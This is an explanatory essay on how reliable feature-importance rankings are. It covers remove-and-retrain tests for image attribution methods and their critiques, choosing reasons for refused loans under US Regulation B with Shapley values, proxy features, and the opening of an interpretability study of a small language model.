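A feature ranking from one model can be unreliable. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features by how much worse the best trees became when each feature was removed. It compared the ranking from the single best tree with that from 10,000 near-optimal trees. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset but −0.22 for a banking one. With the best 100 trees instead of one, the correlation rose to 0.89 and 0.64, so a fairly small set of models can be much more informative than a single model.

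Even models that make the same predictions can rank features differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that 35.4% of pairs of such models had substantially different feature rankings, with a rank correlation below 0.5.

The importance values found also depend on which types of model are included. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compared a set of decision trees with a set that mixed several types of model. The scaled importance of the prior-offences feature was near 0 or near 1 in most of the trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many of the models in the mixed set. A claim about "every good model" therefore applies only to the types of model that the analyst searched.

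*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* applied the idea to logistic regressions that each used at most ten of 1,000 simulated features. Among the 1,000 best models found, two correlated features were nearly interchangeable and had similar importance scores.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. If retraining can reverse the order of two nearly interchangeable features, a complete ranking must either change with the model or be wrong for some models.

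*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a method that ranks one feature above another only when every good model agrees on the order, and leaves the other pairs unranked. For the recidivism models, the method would leave race and prior offences unranked relative to each other. Prior offences matter more in most of the good models, but some models with a ratio near 1.05 for race have a ratio as low as 1.025 for prior offences.

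## Removing pixels and retraining an image classifier

The recidivism models had six features, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, contains about 150,000 numbers. Most pixels closely resemble their neighbours. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which have no single weight for each pixel, so researchers use attribution methods to estimate how much each pixel contributed to a particular prediction.

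These estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true answer for a large network. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on automatic ways to evaluate explanations, sorted their metrics into 41 groups, and concluded that the field has no agreed standard. One widely used test is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (This is a different Hooker from the co-author of *Please Stop Permuting Features*.)

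### Why blanked images are hard to interpret

An older test blanks the highest-scoring pixels and measures how quickly the trained classifier starts to fail. But a partly blanked photograph looks unlike anything in the training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift, so the classifier may fail either because it has lost information or because the image is unfamiliar. Shuffling creates a similar problem when it produces impossible records.

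Hooker and colleagues measured the size of the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their network, a ResNet-50, classified 76.68% of the clean test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the category was still there, but the old network couldn't handle the damaged images. A drop in accuracy after blanking can therefore come from the unfamiliar damage as well as from lost information.

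### How ROAR works

ROAR tests an attribution method in four steps:

1. Train a classifier and use the attribution method to score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel. Make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. For each copy, train a new network from random starting weights and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
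4. Compare the accuracy with that of networks trained after the removal of random pixels. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than random removal does.

Hooker and colleagues also compared the methods with a Sobel filter, which finds edges in an image without using the classifier. They tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. In a variant called keep-and-retrain, they kept the highest-scoring pixels and replaced the rest. These are some of the ImageNet results:

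| Ranking | Accuracy with the top 90% removed | Accuracy with only the top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Sobel filter | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.4% | 53.4% |

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. Integrated gradients adds up these sensitivities along a path from a blank image, and guided backpropagation ignores negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels. In the removal test, all three methods did worse than removing pixels at random, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed.

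SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both calculate scores for 15 copies of the image, each with random noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these scores, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, generally did no better than random. Squaring the scores without averaging gave a small improvement.

### The 16-feature linear test

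Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, generated by

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The outcome is "yes" when the signal z is above 0. The noise η affects all the features, while ε is separate noise for each one. The lists a and d contain fixed random numbers that set how strongly each feature responds to z and to η. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the outcome.

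They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model it stayed flat until all 12 uninformative features were gone. They concluded that testing without retraining had made a completely wrong ranking look good.

However, the 12 features are suppressor variables. They record η, which the model needs to cancel. Suppose the four nonzero entries of a are all 1, and the entries of d are all 1 except for −1 at the fourth feature. The best weights are then in these proportions:

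- 0.875 for each of the first three features
- 1.125 for the fourth
- −0.125 for each of the other 12

The four informative features together contribute 3 × 0.875 − 1.125 = 1.5 units of the noise η, and the small weights on the 12 uninformative features subtract 12 × 0.125 = 1.5 units. With all 16 features, the model is right about 85% of the time. Setting the 12 uninformative features to their mean of 0 lowers its accuracy to about 58%. A retrained model reaches 83%, because it can weight the informative features in the proportions 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which cancel the noise without the other 12.

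The fixed model therefore relied on the 12 features, even though their weights were small and the outcome was unrelated to them. The "worst" ranking is wrong about which features are informative, but the fall in accuracy without retraining did result from how the fitted model worked.

Hooker and colleagues caution that a model that selects features, such as one with an L1 penalty, may put all the weight on one of two identical features, as with the copied words earlier. A correct ranking puts the unused copy last. When ROAR removes the used copy, the retrained model puts the weight on the other, so accuracy stays the same and the correct ranking gets a bad score. To avoid this, they propose blanking every ignored feature before retraining.

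They say ordinary linear models and deep networks don't have this limitation because every input can contribute to the prediction. But if the old model had given the second copy a weight of 0.01 instead of zero, the remedy would not apply, even though the problem would be almost the same, because the new model could still move the weight to that copy.

### What the retrained model says about the old one

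The central objection to ROAR is that it measures how well a new model can perform with the remaining data, although attribution methods are supposed to describe the original model. Leave-one-feature-out refitting has the same limitation. Sarpong and Commey still call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift, although the repeated training takes a lot of computation. Researchers also use it to draw conclusions about the original model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to about 30% when half the pixels were removed using its method, a larger drop than with any competing method. It takes its ROAR results as evidence that the method best identifies the features essential to the model's decisions.

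Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the original and retrained models differ, though only in their training, but they argue that ROAR is still informative. If accuracy falls much more than it does after removing random pixels, they argue, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the model had no use for the pixels or other pixels contain the same information. To detect such redundancy, they remove larger and larger shares of the pixels and look for a sudden drop in accuracy when none of the remaining pixels contain that information.

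The first part of the reply is reasonable when both models learn to use similar features, but training doesn't guarantee this. The old model may not have learned to use a helpful feature that the new one would have learned to use. Removing that feature would lower the new model's accuracy, even though the old model never used it.

The reply about redundancy works for a small group of duplicated features. It is less convincing for photographs, where a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53% accuracy. A sudden drop in accuracy also shows only that the features in a group contained the same information, not which of them the old model used.

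*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of the lost detail. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 unit in the first pixel and 2 units in the second, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. One attribution method ranks the first pixel higher, and another the second. Accuracy falls only after both pixels are removed, so both methods get the same score. The paper proposes shifting each image gradually in the direction given by the attribution scores, then using an image generator to make the result realistic again.

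In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) found a similar problem with data other than images. They applied ROAR to neural networks that predicted house prices in Bangalore and the mass measured in electron collisions at CERN. As they removed more features, the error rose almost in a straight line, so the features ranked first seemed to matter no more than those ranked last. They suggest either the attribution methods had failed or combinations of the remaining features could replace most of the missing ones.

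Redundancy is the more likely explanation for at least the collision data. In a test without retraining, changing features in the order given by SHAP moved the predictions much faster than changing them in a random order. The ranking therefore contained some information about the fixed model, although this test measured changes in individual predictions, while ROAR measures overall error.

### Masks that reveal the class

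Retraining also creates a problem because the network can learn from the pattern of missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, and ROAR blanks it. The new network can get the answer from the position of the blank area, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good method gets a bad score.

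They describe the problem with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M is the mask of removed pixels and x′ is the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class available to the new network. The first term on the right is the part from the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask. The third subtracts what the mask would add to the information already in the altered image. When a constant colour fills the removed pixels, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is about zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

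To measure this effect, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete images.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together.

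They then ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a constant fill and retraining, and 0.61 with the new fill. The new fill also changed the order of the methods. Among four versions of integrated gradients, ordinary SmoothGrad came first, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done very well in the original ROAR experiments, came last.

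With the new fill, the rankings of attribution methods were also similar with and without retraining, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds and means that it tests the original model again. But these high correlations are for rankings of attribution methods on image classifiers, and they don't show that removing a feature always gives similar results with and without retraining. In the 16-feature example, the results for the 12 suppressors differ by 25 percentage points, even though the fill value was already the correct mean.

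*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the leak differently, by choosing the masks without using the image or its class, so the masks can't contain information about the class. It also uses the same kind of masking in training and testing.

### Better scores from blurring

The shape of the removed area can affect the result even if the attribution scores have nothing to do with the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of 200 bird species, then retrained:

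| Share removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing a rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Scattered random pixels and a rectangle can both be chosen for removal without using the classifier, yet the rectangle looks like an excellent explanation by ROAR's standard. Scattered pixels are easy to infer from the neighbours that remain, while a rectangle can hide an entire bird. Beating scattered random removal is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method has found what the model uses.

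Song and colleagues next tested whether blurring the maps of real attribution methods would improve their scores. They made 81 comparisons, using three datasets, nine attribution or baseline maps and three removal rates. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of them, and replacing each value with the highest value nearby improved it in 74. ROAD didn't solve the problem, since the same two changes improved its score in 78 and 76 comparisons. Many of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

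They argue that these improvements can't come from additional information about the model. Blurring uses only the existing map, and by the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, such processing can't add information about anything else. They also construct an example with two coin flips in which the outcome always equals the first. An attribution map marks either the first or the second flip as important, with equal probability. Replacing it with a map that always ranks the first flip higher removes all information about the model but improves the ROAR score, because ROAR now always removes the flip that determines the outcome.

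Blurring may make noisy pixel scores more accurate without adding information, though, as averaging can do for noisy measurements. Some of the 76 improvements could therefore be genuine. The rectangle is harder to defend because its position is random.

Song and colleagues also found that the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and removal rate. The correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, since objects are compact and a good map of an object should be fairly smooth. But it offers another possible explanation for the original results, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Song and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon ROAR, but they recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps with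 the scores and not ranking methods by ROAR alone.

### Pixels that count against the prediction

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why respected methods did worse than random. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so strongly negative pixels stay in the image until the end, and a new network can learn from them.

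Suppose a certain shape appears in 100 images of trucks and 60 images of cars, and the classifier treats it as evidence for a truck. The shape gets a high score in the truck images and a negative score in the car images. ROAR removes it from the trucks but leaves it in the cars. An image with this shape was more likely to show a truck before the removal, but afterwards it always shows a car. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the removal makes the surviving evidence more informative.

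A pixel can get a negative importance score when it supports the correct class. An image classifier converts the raw scores for each class into probabilities that add up to 1. If a pixel adds 1 to the raw score of the correct class but 2 to the score of every other class, it lowers the probability of the correct class.

The sign problem can be severe in logistic regression too. Take a model with 20 independent standard normal features and equal positive weights. If it predicts "yes", the ten features that contribute most to the prediction are the ten with the highest values. If it predicts "no", they are the ten with the lowest values. Replacing these features with their mean of 0 leaves low values in the "yes" cases and high values in the "no" cases. A retrained model can make all its weights negative and recover almost every old prediction:

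| Ten features removed from each case | Old predictions that the new model can recover |
|---|---|
| Random features | 75% |
| Highest contributions to the predicted class | 99.7% |
| Largest contributions, ignoring the sign | 59% |

The contributions in this example are exactly right, but they look much worse than random when ranked with their signs and better than random when the signs are ignored. Similarly, the two most successful methods in the ROAR experiments both discarded the sign.

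The ImageNet results also fit this explanation. With integrated gradients, networks trained on the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels reached 68.2% accuracy, and those trained on the highest-scoring tenth reached 70.4%. Both did better than networks trained on a random tenth, as you would expect if strongly negative and strongly positive pixels were both informative.

### Keeping the top pixels and fine-tuning

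One solution is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues point out that this still leaves redundant pixels for the new network to use. They prefer to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and see how well a new network does when trained on what is left. Hooker and colleagues had tried this keep-and-retrain test and dismissed it because it separated the methods poorly. Cai and colleagues think the removal test seemed better at separating them only because it compared signed scores, which suffer from the sign problem, with unsigned scores.

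They also propose keep-and-fine-tune, which continues training the original network instead of starting again. The most restricted version changes only the last layer, not the earlier layers that turn the pixels into more abstract features. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this version is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results when 10% of the pixels remain. Lower accuracy is better in the first column, and higher in the other two.

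| Ranking | Top pixels removed, full retraining | Top pixels kept, full retraining | Top pixels kept, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3% | 63.3% | 19.1% |
| Gradient | 74.1% | 72.6% | 19.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 84.2% | 83.5% | 23.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 79.5% | 83.9% | 31.6% |

All three methods do worse than random in the removal test and better than random in the other two. Cai and colleagues ran the last-layer version on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. With 10% of the pixels left, accuracy was 13.0% for random pixels, 24.7% for integrated gradients and 35.6% for a version of integrated gradients that averages over noisy paths.

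Some of the negative results remain under the new test. With half the pixels left, the ResNet-50 reached 38.1% with random pixels, 32.4% with the gradient and 31.9% with SmoothGrad. On a Swin transformer, a different type of network, integrated gradients was barely better than random, at 9.9% against 8.0% with a tenth of the pixels left. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the path that integrated gradients follows. For example, for the function (x₁ − x₂)², the method gives both features a score of zero when they change together from 0 to 1, although changing either one alone would change the output.

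The case for keep-and-fine-tune is also partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to be the best of the three methods on theoretical grounds, and they treat the fact that the test ranked it first as evidence for the test. Integrated gradients may have an advantage because the removed pixels are filled in from the same blank image it uses as a reference. The shape of the kept area can also reveal the class, just as the shape of a removed area can. This leak makes a method look better in a keep test, whereas it makes a good method look bad in ROAR.

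Fine-tuning only the last layer keeps the test closer to the original network, because the new layer uses features that network already computed. A logistic regression loses this advantage because it has no earlier layers, so fine-tuning its last layer means refitting the whole model.

### Reading a flat accuracy curve

Suppose an analyst removes the lowest-ranked features first, retrains after each step and finds that accuracy stays flat. This shows that a new model of the same type, trained in the same way, predicts about as well without those features as long as the others remain. That helps the analyst decide whether to keep collecting them, but it doesn't show that the original model ignored them. In the 16-feature example, accuracy barely changes when the 12 uninformative features are removed and the model is retrained, but the original model loses 27 percentage points when they are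 removed without retraining.

A flat curve also doesn't show that a low-ranked feature is uninformative, since it may be one of several copies.

When the analyst removes the highest-ranked features first, a flat curve means that the low-ranked features are enough for a new model. The ranking may still be correct, and the original model may not have relied on those features. One of them may duplicate a removed feature and have had a weight of zero until retraining.

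To find out whether the original model relied on a low-ranked feature, the analyst has to test that model without retraining it, replacing the feature with values that keep the input realistic.

Even the claim about a new model is only approximate, because a curve can look flat despite a small drop in accuracy, as in the two-feature model. With 50,000 test images and an accuracy of about 77%, the standard error of a single network's accuracy is roughly 0.2 percentage points.

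## Reasons given for a refused loan

A lender that refuses an application has to explain the model that made the decision, not a retrained version of it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusals and forbids discrimination based on traits such as race and sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and publishes an official interpretation of them. These rules apply two thresholds to the same scoring model. A refusal notice must name the principal reasons, so the lender has to rank them, while the ban on considering a protected characteristic applies however small its weight in the model.

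### Principal reasons and protected characteristics

Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action" (quoted in the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, 2022). An adverse action is a refusal or another unfavourable decision, such as closing an account.

The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, doesn't set a number of reasons but says that "disclosure of more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful". The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But it must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see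 how it relates to creditworthiness. The notice therefore has to describe the model rather than the causes of default, and even a suppressor variable could be a principal reason.

In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the CFPB took the position that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing a loan. It withdrew this circular and a 2023 one on sample refusal forms, along with many other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025) that described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it still covers complex models.

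Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender "shall not take a prohibited basis into account in any system of evaluating" creditworthiness. The prohibited bases are race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of certain consumer credit rights. Exceptions include special programmes that extend credit to people who would otherwise probably not get it.

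The regulation doesn't mention the size of a weight, so read literally, it forbids a coefficient of 0.001 on sex as much as a coefficient of 1. This matches the broadest meaning of "used", which is having any influence at all.

A small weight can affect many people. Suppose that, before the model counts membership of a protected group, members' log-odds of repayment are normally distributed around the lender's cut-off, with a standard deviation of 2. If membership then lowers the log-odds by 0.02, about 0.4% of members, or 4,000 in a million, fall below the cut-off because of it. But a contribution of 0.02 would rarely be among an applicant's four largest, so the notices would probably not list it.

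That limits one of the notices' original purposes. A 1976 Senate report, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, argued that lenders who have to explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. Finding a small weight on a protected characteristic requires inspecting the model itself.

Age is a partial exception to the ban. A statistically sound scoring system may use it, as long as being elderly does not count against an applicant. The official interpretation requires that applicants aged 62 or older get at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group. The test therefore depends on the direction of the effect, not its size. A model that adds 0.01 to the log-odds of repayment for each year of age passes, but a scorecard fails if it gives 30 points to people aged 50 to 61 and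 29 to older people.

### Choosing the reasons for one applicant

The CFPB gives two example methods for choosing the principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average score and select the factors with the largest shortfalls:

- One method uses the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score.
- The other uses the average among all applicants.

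A lender may also use any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example.

In a logistic regression, a factor's score is its coefficient times its value, so the shortfall is

coefficient × (reference value − applicant's value)

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo use essentially the same formula for linear models.

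Suppose a model of repayment has a standardised coefficient of 1.0 for income and 0.3 for payment record. A refused applicant is half a standard deviation below the reference for income but four below it for payment record. Income contributes 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the shortfall and payment record contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Payment record is the main reason for this refusal, although its coefficient is less than a third of income's. If the applicant's income had equalled the reference value, income would have contributed nothing.

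How often this reversal happens depends on the comparison group. Suppose the two features are independent and normally distributed, and the lender refuses the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants. Payment record is the larger reason for only about 3% of refused applicants when they are compared with the average of all applicants, but for about 25% when they are compared with the average of those who barely passed. Applicants who barely passed also have low incomes, on average 0.8 standard deviations below the mean for all applicants, so low income explains less of the difference between them and the people refused. Both methods are acceptable under the official interpretation, but they would give many applicants a different main reason.

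Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found a similar change in a simulation with a more complex model. One applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit. The late payment was the largest reason for the refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Credit use became the largest reason when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

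Nair and colleagues discuss several other references. A common choice is a profile with very high values on every feature. Another is the point on the model's decision boundary closest to the applicant, which shows the smallest change that would lead to approval. For a logistic regression with standardised features, the shortest path to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its coefficient, so each contribution is proportional to the coefficient squared. Every refused applicant would therefore get the same ranking of reasons, ordered by coefficient size, with income first and payment record a distant second.

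A reason for a low score is also different from evidence that the applicant will default. Sudjianto and Burakov measure that evidence by how much a factor changes the odds of default once the rest of the record is known. If it raises the probability of default from 10% to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, or 0.81 on the log-odds scale. Credit use may add little evidence once payment history is known, even if it accounts for much of the gap between the applicant's score and a passing one. They note that their measure doesn't give a legal reason for refusal, because it doesn't explain that gap.

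### Shapley values

Multiplying coefficients by differences works because a logistic regression adds up its features. In a model with interactions, the effect of one factor depends on another, and their joint effect has to be divided between them. Nair and colleagues divide it using the Shapley value, which Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a group's gains among its members.

Their version, called Baseline Shapley, starts from the profile of an approved applicant. It changes the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values and records how much each change raises the log-odds of default. Because the result can depend on the order of the changes, the method averages over every possible order. For K factors, the contribution of factor k is

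φₖ = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of the factors other than k, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The value v(S) is the model's log-odds when the factors in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k.

The contributions always add up to the full difference between the applicant and the reference. In a logistic regression without interactions, every order gives a factor the same contribution, its coefficient times the difference in values, so averaging changes nothing. In general, the formula for K factors needs the model's output for 2ᴷ combinations of values, which is eight for three factors and about a million for 20.

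*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which this division affects the notice. A short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

If the credit history changes first, it adds nothing, and the high credit use then adds 4. In the opposite order, the credit history adds the 4. The average is 2 for each:

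| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would help the applicant more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

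Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking by the last column doesn't work in general. Suppose the model instead adds 4 if either factor is bad, and both are bad. Correcting only one changes nothing, so both factors score zero in that column. The Shapley values are still 2 and 2, so they don't distinguish an applicant who has to correct both factors from one who has to correct only one.

The example also depends on the length of the notice, since a notice with four reasons would name all four factors. A lender could also treat credit history and credit use as one factor, which would have a value of 4 and come first. The Wells Fargo method groups related features this way, but the result then depends on how the lender chooses the groups.

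### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Whether a notice like this counts as faithful to the model depends on the test. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common ones:

- Infidelity measures how badly an explanation's importance scores predict the changes in the output when someone changes the input.
- Sufficiency measures how much the output falls when only the features named in the explanation remain.
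- Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when those features are removed.

They construct a model with four features whose output is 20 for the case in question. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different scores to the features, and each one names its two highest-scoring features:

| Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
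|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each test. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, which result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published tests in these terms. All eight check an explanation against the model's outputs, so in their view the tests are different versions of one idea of faithfulness. A list of features could mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that those features are enough to produce it. Better measurement can't settle which meaning is right, so people have to choose a test that suits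 the explanation's purpose.

This account is convincing for tests of a fixed model, but it doesn't cover tests such as ROAR, which retrain the model. The conflict in the example also requires interactions. In an ordinary logistic regression, once the lender has chosen a reference, the features with the largest contributions do best on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The exact contributions also have zero infidelity on the log-odds scale, so the same explanation ranks first on all three tests, though the choice of reference remains open.

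Shanklin and colleagues then rewrite the Wells Fargo procedure as a test of notices. The test replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and records how far the log-odds of default fall. A notice's score is the correlation between the size of the fall and the number of factors in the group that the notice names. With four factors, 36% of the comparisons replace one factor, 27% replace two and 36% replace three. When group sizes are weighted like this, the best notice of a given length always names the factors with the largest Shapley values.

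They use this version to examine which parts of the procedure suit a refusal notice. They favour a reference close to the passing score, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, but the researchers' own example sets every feature at its 75th percentile, which describes an unusually strong applicant.

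Shanklin and colleagues don't settle how to treat interactions. Dividing a joint effect among the factors avoids counting it twice, but applicants who want to improve their chances need to know which corrections would help most. The regulation gives little guidance, because its two example methods rely on a separate score for each factor, which a model with interactions may not provide.

### Deleting a protected feature

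The simplest way to comply with the ban is to leave the protected feature out of the model. But when the lender fits a new model without it, the weights on other features can change to make up for its absence.

Suppose the original model gives a protected feature z a coefficient of 0.5 and a neighbourhood feature n a coefficient of 0. Both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and neither is correlated with the other features. On average, z is then 0.8 times n, so the best available substitute for 0.5·z is

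0.5 × 0.8·n = 0.4·n

Without z, a linear regression would raise the coefficient of n from 0 to 0.4. A logistic regression would raise it to slightly less, because omitting a useful feature shrinks the remaining coefficients a little.

The differences between groups shrink but don't disappear. In the original model, applicants one standard deviation higher on z have log-odds 0.5 higher on average. In the new model, the difference is about 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, or 64% of the original. If the correlation were perfect, n would receive the full weight and every decision would stay the same.

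The weight moves because the lender retrains the model. If the lender instead set the coefficient of z to zero and kept the rest of the model, n would still have a coefficient of 0, though the model would predict less accurately. The lender might also find an equally accurate model that relies less on substitutes for z, as some good recidivism models did not rely on race. If the protected feature was a suppressor, deleting it can strengthen its link with the score, as in the earlier hiring example.

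Until 2026, Regulation B endorsed an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could break the law if it disadvantaged a protected group and the lender could not justify it. A final rule published in April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the test on the grounds that the Act doesn't authorise it. The revised § 1002.6 still covers neutral factors that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people.

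Intent therefore matters for the neighbourhood feature but not for the protected feature itself. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules*, a lender may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, even without "a conscious intent to discriminate", so a lender that puts a tiny weight on sex breaks the rule even if it didn't mean to. If refitting the model moves a much larger weight to a neighbourhood feature, the lender probably doesn't break the revised regulation unless it chose or used that feature to discriminate.

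The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued over the new rule in May 2026, arguing that the Act itself allows claims based on discriminatory effects. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on July 21. The court's schedule for written arguments runs until January 12, 2027.

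## Small and large weights inside a small language model

A lender can list every factor in its scoring model, but a language model has at least millions of weights, most of which connect internal quantities that nobody chose or named. Researchers who want to understand such a model need to know which weights they can ignore.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. With only two possible tokens, softmax is the logistic function applied to the difference between their logits. The last step therefore resembles a logistic regression with thousands of outcomes.

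In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of the AI company Anthropic studied a model small enough to analyze completely. It is a transformer, the standard type of network for language models, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its log loss on new text is 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), compared with 8.32 for giving every token the same probability.

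### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million direct weights

The transformer represents each token as a list of 256 numbers, called the residual stream. Four attention heads add information from earlier tokens to this list. A block of 1,024 neurons then takes the list as input and adds its results back to it. A final matrix converts the list into logits.

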